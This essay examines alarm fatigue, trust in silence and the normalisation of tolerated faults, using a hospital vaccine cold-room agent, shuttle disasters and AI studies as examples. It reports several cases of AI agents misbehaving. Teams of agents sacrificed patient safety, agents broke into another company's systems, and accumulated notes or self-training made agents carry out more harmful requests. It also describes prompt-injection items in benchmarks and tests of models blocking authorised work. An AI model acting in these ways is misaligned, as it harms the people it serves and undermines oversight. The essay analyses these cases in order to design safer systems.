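The best-known explanation is the cry-wolf effect, in which people learn that an alarm is unreliable and stop believing it. A nurse in the Swedish study made the same comparison, saying that after many meaningless alarms, you assume the next one is meaningless too. Bonafide and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people exposed to many false alarms quickly learned to ignore them or respond more slowly.

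Workload can cause the same delay without any loss of trust, because a nurse who believes every alarm can still be in only one room at a time.

People may also respond to alarms in proportion to their reliability. In the strictest form of this behavior, called probability matching, a person who finds that 10% of alarms are real answers about 10% of them. This saves effort but works badly if the alarms look alike. Only 0.5% of unchecked high readings from T3 are real, so a pharmacist who matched that rate would answer about four of the agent's 734 calls a year, and probably none of the four would be about a real warming.

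People are better at choosing which alarms to answer when they have other information. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues filmed the rooms of ten newborns in intensive care (*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, 2017). When nurses were outside the room, they responded to only 26% of critical alarms within 90 seconds. But they were more likely to respond to a slow heartbeat than to low oxygen, to alarms that lasted longer, and to babies in unstable condition. Some of what looks like fatigue may be sensible triage, especially since the typical low-oxygen alarm ended within ten seconds.

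The remedy depends on why people aren't responding to alarms. If they have stopped believing the alarms, better checks help. If they are overloaded, fewer alarms or more staff help. If they are choosing which alarms to answer, they need enough evidence to choose well.

### Trusting silence too much

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that nothing is wrong because no alarm has sounded. In the monitors that Drew and colleagues studied, prolonged electrical noise triggers a warning and suspends the detection of abnormal rhythms, including fatal ones. Anyone who missed that warning could take the silence to mean that the patient was fine. An intensive care nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who had her back to a patient when the patient's blood pressure suddenly dropped. Someone had silenced the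 alarm, so nobody noticed in time.

Fadurudeen measured how an AI assistant can encourage this mistake. A Claude model gave advice in 69 test cases where an official weather alert was active. When it could not see the alerts, 38% of its answers implied that conditions were calm. Telling it to admit that it could not see alerts did not help (45% still implied calm), but showing it the alerts eliminated the problem. Fadurudeen labelled all the answers alone and tested only one model. Even so, a builder should not rely on the model to mention that a data source is missing, since the harness can add that information.

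Reducing false alarms may make people trust silence more. If the cold-room agent calls only when T4 has also risen, its calls become far more believable, but it stays silent during one in ten real warmings. The pharmacist should know about these missed warmings. A small display could show when the agent last read each sensor and which faults it is currently tolerating, without sending anyone a message.

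### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

Coding agents often ask permission before they act. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are safe.

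In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with fatigue, but it is only a small part of the problem, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may have been less careful than usual, since none of their own code was at risk in the test environment.

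An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of how long the session had lasted. The testers rejected only six commands that the check had allowed. Adding their review to the automated check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6% and meant dozens of interruptions per session. Anthropic sells the product and had reason to want this result, but that motive doesn't easily explain such a large gap.

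In the new default mode, the check replaces most requests for approval. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking for approval each time. People see fewer requests as a result, and a larger share of them concern something unusual. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

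Users reviewed plans more critically than single commands, rejecting 39% of the plans. Some users probably just wanted something different, so the rejections don't show that they were better at spotting danger. But making one decision about a whole plan is less tiring than making 50 about its parts, and users can see what the parts are for.

### The San Francisco power cut

During the power cut of December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent requests for confirmation faster than its remote workers could answer them. A backlog like this can form even when workers still trust the requests. If a team working at full speed can answer 60 requests an hour and 90 arrive, the backlog grows by 30 an hour, so after two hours a new request waits an hour.

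The surge also slowed answers on Waymo's hotline for police, firefighters and ambulance crews, the company said at a public hearing reported by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. At least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. A company should therefore keep separate staff for urgent calls, so that routine requests cannot delay those calls.

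Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. An operator with a fleet of agents could write such a plan in advance, including how large a backlog would trigger it.

### What unanswered calls cost

If the cold-room agent calls about every high reading and the pharmacist always answers, the hospital pays about $44,000 a year for the interruptions and loses no vaccine. If the pharmacist answers only 90% of the calls, and each unanswered call still costs $60, the hospital also loses about $14,600 worth of vaccine, for a yearly total of about $58,600. If the pharmacist answered fewer than about 30% of the calls, the hospital would lose less money with an agent that never called.

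If the agent checked T4 first and people answered only 90% of its 18 or so calls a year, the yearly cost would be about $28,800, half as much as with the constant calls. The response rate could drop to 78% before this policy cost as much as calling every time and having every call answered. The check saves money even if people answer every call, so builders can justify it without proving that alarm fatigue exists.

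### Priority, evidence and grouping

The cheapest policy in the earlier comparison was to call if either T4 had risen or T3 was still high after two minutes. It makes about 54 calls a year, but they are not equally urgent:

| What the checks show | Readings a year | Chance of real warming | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both point to warming | 4 | 82% | Phone the pharmacist at once |
| Only one does | 50 | 0.8% | Send a message asking for a check within 30 minutes, then phone |
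| Neither does | 680 | 0.001% | Log it |

The middle group still deserves a check, because 0.8% is above the 0.15% at which a call becomes worthwhile. But if all 54 calls sounded the same, the pharmacist would learn that more than nine in ten were false and might treat the four urgent ones as probably false too. Separate priorities also give the agent a reason to wait for T3's second reading after T4 has risen, because the result now changes the response.

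The message should contain the evidence. The alarm system at the hospital where Bonafide and colleagues filmed texted nurses only the room number and the word "monitor". More than half of the nurses that Joshi and colleagues surveyed wanted to see the patient's heart and breathing traces on their handsets. The cold-room agent could write that T3 has read above 8 °C for two minutes, that T4 has risen too, that the chance of real warming is about 80%, and when the vaccines will spoil. The harness should fill in the figures so that the model cannot exaggerate or understate them. The message should also state what the agent has already done, as in a coding agent's request for help.

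Better information can help even if people receive every alarm. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* tested a wearable device that helped nurses on a simulated ward sort alarms without hiding any. Three of the 30 alarms in each scenario were important, and nurses reached those much faster with the device. The effect may be smaller on a real ward, which has more distractions.

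Grouping alarms reduces the number of messages and can make them more informative. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* (Hu, 2019) describes software that looks for combinations of alarms that often precede a cardiac or respiratory arrest and are rare in other patients. For example, alarms for an abnormal heart rhythm and a change in blood pressure are more likely to be real when they occur together. If 200 software agents lose access to the same database and the harness combines their reports, the message should list any agent whose symptoms differ from the rest, because a separate hazard could begin during the outage.

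### A named recipient

When everyone hears an alarm, each person may expect someone else to answer it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Nearly all the staff Johansson and colleagues interviewed said that the whole team shared responsibility for alarms. One physician said that when the nurse was away, alarms kept sounding because the others thought they were "someone else problem".

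Teams of AI agents behave similarly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same programming tasks to single agents and to teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Doing both was impossible, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

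The teams gave up more than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was only about one point. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models. Tests of a single agent therefore do not predict how a team will behave.

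Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the records of each run and note whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over an ordinary team these three behaviours accounted for:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Extra cases left after allowing for the three behaviours |
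|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 12 points |

*Averages across five models. The group chat's 13 points could be due to chance.*

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program, with permission to change any part of it. Its advantage came mostly from the three behaviours, while the written specification seems to have made the agents more cautious in other ways. Using both the safety lead and the specification was the most reliable arrangement. It did not reliably help to add reviews by other agents, to tell every coder that safety was their personal responsibility, or to require coders to report concerns to the manager. A reporting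 rule does nothing if no agent runs the test that would reveal the problem, and the manager could not edit the program.

The model that labelled the records had access to each run's outcome, which may have biased its labels and exaggerated the link. The link was also weaker in the news task, and all the agents were Claude models. But the result is consistent with what the Swedish staff described. An escalation should go to one named person with the authority to act, such as the pharmacist on duty, rather than to a shared inbox. In a team of agents, one agent should be responsible for checking the combined result and have permission to stop the work.

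### When nobody answers

A named person may be asleep or busy, so every escalation needs a time limit and a second recipient. If each of two people answers 90% of calls independently, at least one will answer 99% of them. That rate will be lower if something can keep both from answering, such as a failed phone network or a staff meeting. The harness should keep calling until a recipient accepts responsibility, even if someone has opened the message, and should restart the calls if T3 and T4 keep rising.

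The builder also has to decide what the agent does if nobody responds. An agent waiting for permission to delete files or pay an invoice should treat silence as a refusal. But for a monitoring agent, waiting can be the most dangerous choice. The hospital could authorise the cold-room agent in advance to start a backup cooling unit after two unanswered calls and put the stock on hold until a pharmacist has checked it. A taxi waiting at a dark junction also does harm, so by default it should move out of the way if it can do so safely.

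### Whether an alert budget hides real alarms

An alert budget is a limit on how many escalations an agent or group of agents should send in a given period. But an agent might use up the budget on false alarms and then stay silent during a real emergency.

A hard limit would do that. If the cold-room agent followed the 54-call policy but could make only 20 calls a year, it would reach the limit around mid-May. The room would actually warm up two or three times in the rest of the year, and the hospital would lose about $92,000 worth of vaccine.

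However, people who receive too many alarms set their own limits. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that overloaded computer-security analysts suppress whole classes of alerts or skim them by severity, which leaves gaps that attackers can exploit. In one large organisation, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were connected to a real attack. Without a budget, some alerts will still go unread without anyone having chosen which ones.

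The budget is better used as a signal that something needs repair. At 54 calls a year, the agent averages 4.5 a month. If the calls are independent, a month with ten or more will happen by chance only about once in five years. When the agent reaches ten calls in a month, it should keep calling, and the harness should tell the chief pharmacist and the facilities engineer that they need to replace T3, add a better check or arrange more help. Urgent calls should never wait because of the budget, but the agent can combine less urgent messages if each still arrives in time for someone to act.

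Hospitals have had some success reducing alarms at their source. Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, trained nurses in an Iranian intensive care unit to prepare patients' skin for the sensors and adjust the alarm settings. In 100 hours of observation before the training and 100 hours after it, false alarms fell from 552 to 255, and the share of alarms that got an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. The study had no comparison unit, and true alarms nearly doubled, so the patients may also have differed between the two periods. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed studies of such programmes and found that those combining several measures were associated with fewer needless alarms and safer monitoring.

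Any check that reduces the number of calls may also suppress a call about a real hazard, so someone has to look for missed hazards among the events the agent only logged. Random sampling works poorly when hazards are rare. If the agent called only when T4 had risen, about one in 2,000 of its logged readings would be a real warming, and a sample of 100 would have a 5% chance of including one. The hospital would learn more by comparing the agent's log with readings from the separate temperature recorders packed with the vaccines.

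## Keeping a tolerated fault from becoming normal

T3's entry expires after ten days. If no vaccine has spoiled by then, an extension looks reasonable, and so does the one after that. After enough extensions, people may stop thinking of the sensor as broken. Diane Vaughan described this process in her study of the space shuttle Challenger and found that people had largely followed their own rules.

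### The seals on Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after a joint in one of its solid-fuel boosters failed. Rubber O-rings were supposed to stop hot gas from escaping through the joints. The design did not allow for any damage to the rings, but hot gas had eroded some of them on earlier flights.

When engineers first found O-ring erosion, they analysed it, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and let the shuttle fly again. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan describes how the next launches went well, the erosion came back, and NASA kept expanding the range it considered acceptable. NASA also waived the requirements for the O-rings, so flying with minor erosion no longer broke a rule.

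The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) compared this history with a later shuttle disaster and called the first acceptance a turning point. After that, engineers took new erosion as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. They judged each case against the damage they had already accepted, and the board likened their accumulated experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger deviations.

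In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad, and hot gas eroded a primary ring and reached the backup ring behind it. Engineers realised they needed data on how cold affects the seals. But the erosion was within their experience, the backup ring was undamaged, and such cold seemed unlikely to return, so the work got low priority. A year later, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against launching below 53 °F. They did not have enough data to persuade NASA's managers, and Challenger lifted off at 36 °F.

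Vaughan expected to find misconduct, but she told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the records showed a clear decision-making structure that NASA consistently followed. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) therefore treats the launch as a disastrous mistake. The managers were under pressure to launch and overruled their engineers, but years of approved reviews also supported their belief that the risk was acceptable. An audit that checked only whether people followed procedure would have missed the problem. Such an audit would also miss the problem if an agent obeyed its list of tolerated faults while people kept loosening the list.

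### The foam on Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and struck the left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing seven more people. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier flights, and NASA's handling of it resembled its handling of the O-rings:

| Stage | O-rings | Foam |
|---|---|---|
| What the design required | No erosion | No foam striking the shuttle |
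| First acceptance | Engineers judged that the joint could tolerate the damage | NASA repaired the shuttle's tiles and closed the problem |
| Late warning | Hot gas reached a backup ring in January 1985 | Foam struck a booster in October 2002 |
| Response | Tests in the cold got low priority | NASA postponed the deadline for finding the cause |

After the first known foam loss, in 1983, the paperwork described repairs to the tiles but not to the foam that had damaged them. An agent makes the same mistake if it closes a ticket because a retry worked.

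Before the October 2002 incident, NASA had classed every loss it noticed from this part of the tank as an anomaly, which had to be resolved or shown to be harmless before the next launch. This time it assigned only an "action" to find the cause. The answer was due on 5 December, after the next planned launch, and the deadline then slipped until after Columbia's flight, so the shuttle flew twice while the question was unresolved.

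The booster engineers had left a written record of growing concern before Challenger, but the board found no such record for the foam. By then, hardly anyone saw the foam as a danger. The board's account is not fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, because investigators had asked her to join them, according to Columbia Magazine.

### Judging a tolerance before an accident

One objection is that any tolerated fault looks like a warning after an accident. Every shuttle flight had many anomalies, and most did no harm. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) concede in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the full evidence for this kind of drift exists only after a failure. Their case studies show how drift happens but don't measure how often it ends in disaster. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger commission, compared the launches to Russian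 roulette. The Columbia board replied that the comparison works only in hindsight, because someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may be fatal.

A fairer test, using only what people knew at the time, is whether they moved the limit because of new evidence about the fault or only because nothing had gone wrong.

NASA's decision to keep flying after October 2002 fails this test. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the official reasons included 112 flights without dangerous damage from foam, experienced workers, and an unchanged design. The design had in fact changed, and none of these reasons explained why foam came off or what it could do to a wing. NASA had never tested what would happen if foam from that part of the tank hit the wing's leading edge.

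The O-rings are a harder case because NASA had done an experiment. A ring failed only when engineers cut it about three times as deep as the erosion on an earlier flight, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. Nobody understood why the depth of erosion varied, so the next erosion might be three times deeper. The experiment was evidence of how much damage a ring could survive, but not of how much to expect. New evidence should therefore justify a looser limit only if it explains the cause of a fault or shows how bad the fault can become.

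People can also set a limit first and then choose evidence to support it. Feynman describes how NASA limited the running time of certain turbine blades. NASA originally required two sample engines to run without failure for twice the permitted time. The limit later became 1,375 seconds, the time at which inspectors had first found cracks. Officials defended this limit by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, although two others that had run at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. To avoid this, whoever approves a tolerated fault should write down at the start what evidence would justify changing its limits.

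An engineer might open the T3 sensor, find moisture in a connector, and show by experiment that the moisture causes only brief false spikes. That evidence could justify a higher daily limit, but ten more days without spoiled vaccine could not.

### How little a run of successes shows

If a failure has probability p each time, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible after n successes, which is about 3/n when n is large. For 112 shuttle flights, that rate is 2.6%, or one disaster in 38 flights.

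Even that figure is too reassuring, because most flights did not lose foam from the part of the tank in question. After six known foam losses there without a disaster, a risk of up to 39% per foam loss is still plausible. Feynman reports that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it at about one in 100. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without losing a shuttle to support the managers' figure by successes alone.

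The same reasoning applies to the cold room. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether comparing T3 with T4 still catches nine warmings in ten or has stopped catching any. The chance of ten days without a missed warming is 99% if the comparison works and about 90% if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, ten such days multiply the odds that it works by only 1.09. The hospital would need about 11 months without a missed warming to multiply the odds by 20.

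Past successes are also evidence only about the conditions in which they occurred, and no earlier launch had tested the seals at 36 °F. Hochstein (2026) predicts in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that agents will repair many routine outages and then make a rare, complex one worse. A long record of routine repairs would be weak evidence of how an agent would handle that rare outage.

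Near misses are more informative because they are more common than disasters. Feynman argued that unless failure is very rare, troubles and near failures should appear within a reasonable number of flights. The eroded rings were near failures, but NASA counted those flights as successes. A hospital could record every real warming that T4 failed to show, even if someone happened to find the open door in time.

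### Drift in the organization

Companies may give agents more freedom each time nothing goes wrong. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Johann Rehberger, Embrace The Red, December 2025) argues that this is already happening. Companies know about prompt injection, yet many let agents act on untrusted text, and some drop human review because "it worked last time". Rehberger attributes the drift to "temporary" shortcuts that become the new baseline. Willison (2025), in a post with the same title, asks whether anyone will care before an attack causes serious economic harm. Rehberger's essay gives examples of risky practice but doesn't measure how any company's standards have changed.

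Barkett and colleagues identify four conditions that preceded earlier disasters: pressure to deliver, reassurance from past success, warnings that don't reach decision-makers, and weak independent oversight. They find all four at AI developers, but acknowledge that much of their evidence would also fit companies that are learning from experience. They suggest a test close to the one above, checking whether new safety information or competition leads companies to revise their safety policies, but leave that analysis to future work.

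*Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines incidents from that year. An internal team at OpenAI noticed agents misbehaving in late May, but the company did not respond adequately. In July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Lemieux and Abouzeid say that normalization of deviance "remains a hypothesis" here, because a single episode at each organization cannot show repeated acceptance. A company can track what it has repeatedly accepted from its own agents by keeping every version of its list of tolerated faults, with the reason for each change.

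### Drift in the agent's notes

Many agents save notes from finished tasks and read them before new ones. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that once an agent reuses its experience, past events become causes of later decisions. If the cold-room agent writes "T3 high, false reading" 20 times, it may later treat the notes as 20 confirmations, even though nobody checked the room any of those times.

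Direct evidence about tolerated faults is thin. The closest experiments test whether notes from harmless tasks make an agent more willing to carry out harmful requests. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that they do. As a control, the researchers replaced the notes with other text of the same length:

| Model | Harmful requests carried out, no notes | With notes from harmless tasks | With other text of the same length |
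|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3 235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

*Results are for web tasks.*

The content of the notes therefore mattered more than their length. Most notes described how to complete a task, not when to stop. Retrieving more of them made GPT-4o less safe, and no model returned to its original level of safety as the notes accumulated. Adding notes about refused requests limited the decline in safety, but the agent then completed fewer ordinary tasks.

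A single event can also change an agent's behaviour. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that learned from its ratings. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 rounds, until it granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to favour refunds. This was one simulation with ten test questions at each check, so it shows only that such a change can happen.

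In a separate test, Shao and colleagues gave the agents hand-written memories of past experiences in which a shortcut had earned good feedback. Models that made no unsafe choices without these memories made unsafe choices in 71.8% of cases with them. Telling the models to treat the memories only as reference reduced the rate to 51.4%.

A builder should therefore control what goes into the notes as well as how the agent reads them. The harness could record "T3 high, T4 level, room not checked" and add "false reading" only after someone has confirmed it. It should also delete or archive the notes when the entry expires, so that they don't outlast the permission.

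### Drift through training

Developers may also train a model on its own accepted work, in which any mistake that nobody noticed is treated as a success. For example, if the payment team's agent merged the double-charging bug and no customer complained, the next version could learn that a passing rerun is enough to justify a merge. That version would then produce more accepted merges like it.

The available experiments concern harmful requests, not tolerated faults. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained by setting themselves coding tasks. All became less safe, and safety declined gradually in the two they followed over 200 training steps. This happened even when the training data had no openly harmful content. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

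These results make drift through training plausible, but they don't show how quickly a model might learn to ignore a faulty sensor. Until someone measures that, developers should train only on runs where an independent source, such as the temperature recorders packed with the vaccines, has confirmed the outcome. They should also compare each new version with the original model, not just the previous version, because small declines can add up even when each is too small to fail a comparison with the version before it.

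### A baseline that rises with the fault

Suppose the hospital keeps renewing T3's entry while the sensor slowly deteriorates. It starts with two false readings a day, or 60 in a 30-day month, and the number grows by 10% a month. The harness raises an alarm when a month's count is more than three standard deviations above the baseline. For independent events, the standard deviation is the square root of the average, so the first limit is 60 + 3 × √60, or about 83.

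One version of the harness keeps the original baseline. Another resets it every month to the previous month's count:

| Month | False readings a day | Count for the month | Limit with the original baseline | Limit with a monthly reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 66 | 83 | 83 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 88 | 83 (alarm) | 107 |
| 8 | 4.3 | 129 | 83 (alarm) | 149 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 188 | 83 (alarm) | 210 |

The alarm comes in month four with the original baseline, but never during the year with the monthly reset, even though the rate more than triples. A 10% rise stays below three standard deviations until the baseline reaches 900 readings a month, or 30 a day.

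The table assumes that the counts follow the trend exactly. With ordinary random variation, the original baseline would have about an 80% chance of raising an alarm by the end of month four. The moving baseline would probably raise about one alarm by chance during the year, but it would look like a single unusual month, and the next reset would absorb that month into the baseline. A CUSUM with a fixed normal rate would detect the trend sooner than either baseline.

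A moving baseline also affects the decision to call. As false readings become more common, each high reading is less likely to be real. By month 13, the chance that an unchecked reading is real has fallen from 0.5% to just under the 0.15% threshold for calling. An agent without T4 that kept its estimates up to date would then stop calling. Its arithmetic would be correct, but it would be wrong to accept the sensor's condition as given instead of getting it repaired.

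### Renewing and reviewing a tolerance

The harness should therefore keep the original limits and show them beside any later ones. Someone may loosen a limit for a good reason, but the record should give the evidence for the change and the name of the person who approved it. Reviewers can then compare the current limit with the original as well as with the previous one.

An expiry date helps only if renewal requires something new. Aviation limits how long a fault may last, but a hospital that set its own limits could renew an entry indefinitely by repeating the same sentence. For T3, renewal could require an inspection of the sensor, a comparison with the packed recorders, and progress on the repair. The absence of spoiled vaccine should not count as a reason to renew. If the engineer misses the date for finding the cause, the permission should end on that date, so that postponing the investigation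 does not automatically extend it.

The form should also state how many times people have renewed the entry and what the tolerance has cost so far. At the earlier figures, ten days with the faulty sensor and the T4 check cost the hospital about $430 in calls and expected losses. After 36 renewals, the fault has lasted a year and cost about $15,700, though each ten-day cost may have seemed too small to justify an urgent repair. With a working T3, the agent could call at every high reading for about $240 a year.

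After a few renewals, someone outside the task should decide whether to renew again. NASA already had formal reviews, but the board found that they mostly confirmed earlier judgements, so a second signature is not enough. Barkett and colleagues recommend giving safety staff the authority to stop a release, a reporting line separate from the people under pressure to deliver, and a written answer to every objection. For T3, the reviewer could be a pharmacist from another hospital, who should see the original entry and the raw counts before reading the case for renewal.

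Finally, the hospital can suspend the tolerance for one day a month. The agent would call about every high reading that day, and someone would inspect the room and the sensor each time. At two false readings a day, this costs about $120. The exercise is unlikely to catch a real warming, but it makes people look at the fault again, and they will notice if two calls have become six. A software team could also let a flaky test block merges for a day and investigate every failure.

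The builder can also check the agent's notes by giving the working agent's readings to a fresh copy that has the current list of tolerated faults but none of the accumulated notes. If the fresh copy would call and the working agent would not, a person should find out which note changed the decision and whether anyone verified that note.

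## Testing whether an agent's tolerance is calibrated

An agent's tolerance is calibrated if its responses match the risk. The cold-room agent should let T3's false readings pass and still call the pharmacist when the room warms. The room warms too rarely to show whether the agent will make that call, so a developer has to simulate warming, including while the agent is tolerating the fault.

### A test with four conditions

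The test runs the agent with and without the known fault, and with and without a real hazard. Suppose a developer simulates 300 episodes of each combination and gets these invented results:

| Condition | What happens in the simulator | Right response | Mistakes in 300 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | T3 works and the room stays at 5 °C | Carry on | 3 needless calls (1%) |
| Known fault only | T3 gives a false high reading | Log it | 12 needless calls (4%) |
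| Hazard only | T3 works and the room warms | Call | 6 missed warmings (2%) |
| Hazard with the known fault present | The room warms while T3 is faulty and its entry is active | Call | 48 missed warmings (16%) |

Masking is the rise in missed hazards from the third condition to the fourth, which is 14 percentage points here. With 300 episodes per condition, the sampling error is about 4 points either way.

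Most other ways of scoring would hide this problem. The agent handled 94% of all episodes correctly, and it would have scored 96% on the fault and 98% on the hazard if the developer had tested them only separately.

The warmings in the last two conditions should be identical in speed, size and time of day, so that only the fault differs. The developer can then list the warmings the agent caught with a working sensor and missed with a faulty one. The developer can also rerun the fourth condition without T3's entry in the agent's instructions. If the agent then catches more warmings, the permission to tolerate the fault is causing some of the masking.

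Some masking may be unavoidable, because a faulty sensor provides less evidence. The developer can estimate how much is unavoidable by running a simple rule on the same episodes. In the fourth condition, a rule that calls only when T4 has risen would miss about 10% of warmings. A rule that calls if either T4 has risen or T3 is still high after two minutes would miss only about 0.2%, as long as the two checks fail independently. The agent therefore had enough evidence to catch nearly all the warmings but didn't use it.

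The simulated faults need checking too. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing faults from records of agents' activity, has two safeguards worth copying. It compares each faulty run with a matching fault-free run to confirm that the fault leaves a visible sign, and it removes any labels that would give the fault away.

### From test results to a year of use

While T3 is faulty, only the second and fourth conditions can occur in the real room. The test contains equal numbers of each, but in use only about one high reading in 200 is real. The developer can correct for this by applying the error rates from the test to the number of events in a year:

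| | In the test | In a year of use |
|---|---|---|
| False high readings | 300 | 730 |
| Real warmings | 300 | 3.65 |
| Needless calls | 12 | 29 |
| Calls about real warmings | 252 | 3.1 |
| Missed warmings | 48 | 0.58 |
| Share of calls that are about real warmings | 95% | about 10% |

An agent whose calls were nearly always right in the test would be wrong nine times out of ten in the hospital. That is acceptable because a call is worthwhile whenever the chance of warming exceeds 0.15%. The missed warmings matter more. At the usual costs, the hospital would lose about $23,400 worth of vaccine a year and pay about $1,900 for calls, for a total of $25,300, of which masking accounts for about $20,400. The hospital would do better with the simple rule of calling only when T4 has risen, which costs $15,700 a year.

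This conversion corrects only for how often each event occurs. If the simulated warmings are easier to recognise than real ones, the agent will miss more real warmings than the table predicts.

### What existing benchmarks cover

BACKDROP has a similar design. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) ran each of 618 tasks in simulated apps, such as changing a payment password, in a clean version, in versions with one added problem, and in a version with all the problems that fitted the task. The four possible problems were a request from someone without authority, instructions hidden in a record, a request to change an app outside the task, and a failed write. In a failed write, the agent tries to save a change and gets an error that doesn't show whether the change went through.

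Across 16 models, the average success rate dropped from 69.5% in the clean version to 31.3% with all the problems present. The failed write alone reduced it to 56.6%, but it barely affected two of the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.1 went from 96.6% to 96.2%, and GPT-6 Astra from 90.8% to 91.0%.

Up to 18.9% of the failures in the full version of BACKDROP appeared in none of the matching single-problem versions, which supports testing faults and hazards together. But BACKDROP can't measure masking, because the agent has no prior permission to tolerate the failed write, and no version combines the failed write with just one other problem.

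AgentAbstain includes tool failures, but only those that persist and have no safe workaround. The right response is always to stop, so it doesn't test whether an agent can tolerate a fault. On average, the 17 models handled both versions of a task correctly in about 56% of these pairs, from 25.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 to 76.1% for GPT-5.5. They did worst, at 28%, when pieces of evidence conflicted, as T3 and T4 do when one is wrong. Liu and colleagues also looked at tasks in which the reason to stop appeared only during the work. In 74% of the cases where the agent failed to stop, a tool had already given it that reason.

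Industrial simulation may be the best model for testing combinations of faults. *OperAItor* (2026) tests an agent that supervises a simulated chemical process in 20 scenarios, some with three faults that start at different times and affect one another. Without the agent, the plant shuts down in 18 of the 20 scenarios. A similar simulator could test what happens when two tolerated faults combine, as with T3 and T4.

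*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) sorts an agent's choices into six control decisions: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm a sensitive step with the user, and recover from a failure. It then rates 15 benchmarks on six aspects of behaviour to find gaps across the field. Nine directly score tool use, but only two, τ-bench and ToolSandbox, directly score control decisions. One covers memory and state well, and none covers efficiency well. These counts are approximate because the paper's text and table list slightly different benchmarks. None of the six aspects concerns known faults, and the six decisions don't distinguish ordinary work from continuing with a known fault under agreed conditions.

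In *AgentAtlas*, eight models had to say what had gone wrong in a series of agent runs, and their accuracy fell by 14 to 40 points when the prompt no longer listed the possible answers. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote all the questions and answers, and no human checked them, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, a cold-room test in which the agent chooses between "known fault" and "real warming" would probably overstate the agent's ability.

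### Models that hold back authorised work

SteerBench-Work, which Serdar and Mertayak released in August 2026, also tests for the opposite failure, in which a model blocks work it should allow. In each of its 106 scenarios, an agent is about to act. The model reads the user's request, the proposed action and the evidence, then decides whether the action may proceed. Asking a question or requesting approval counts as holding back. The right answer is to proceed in 56 scenarios and to hold back in 50.

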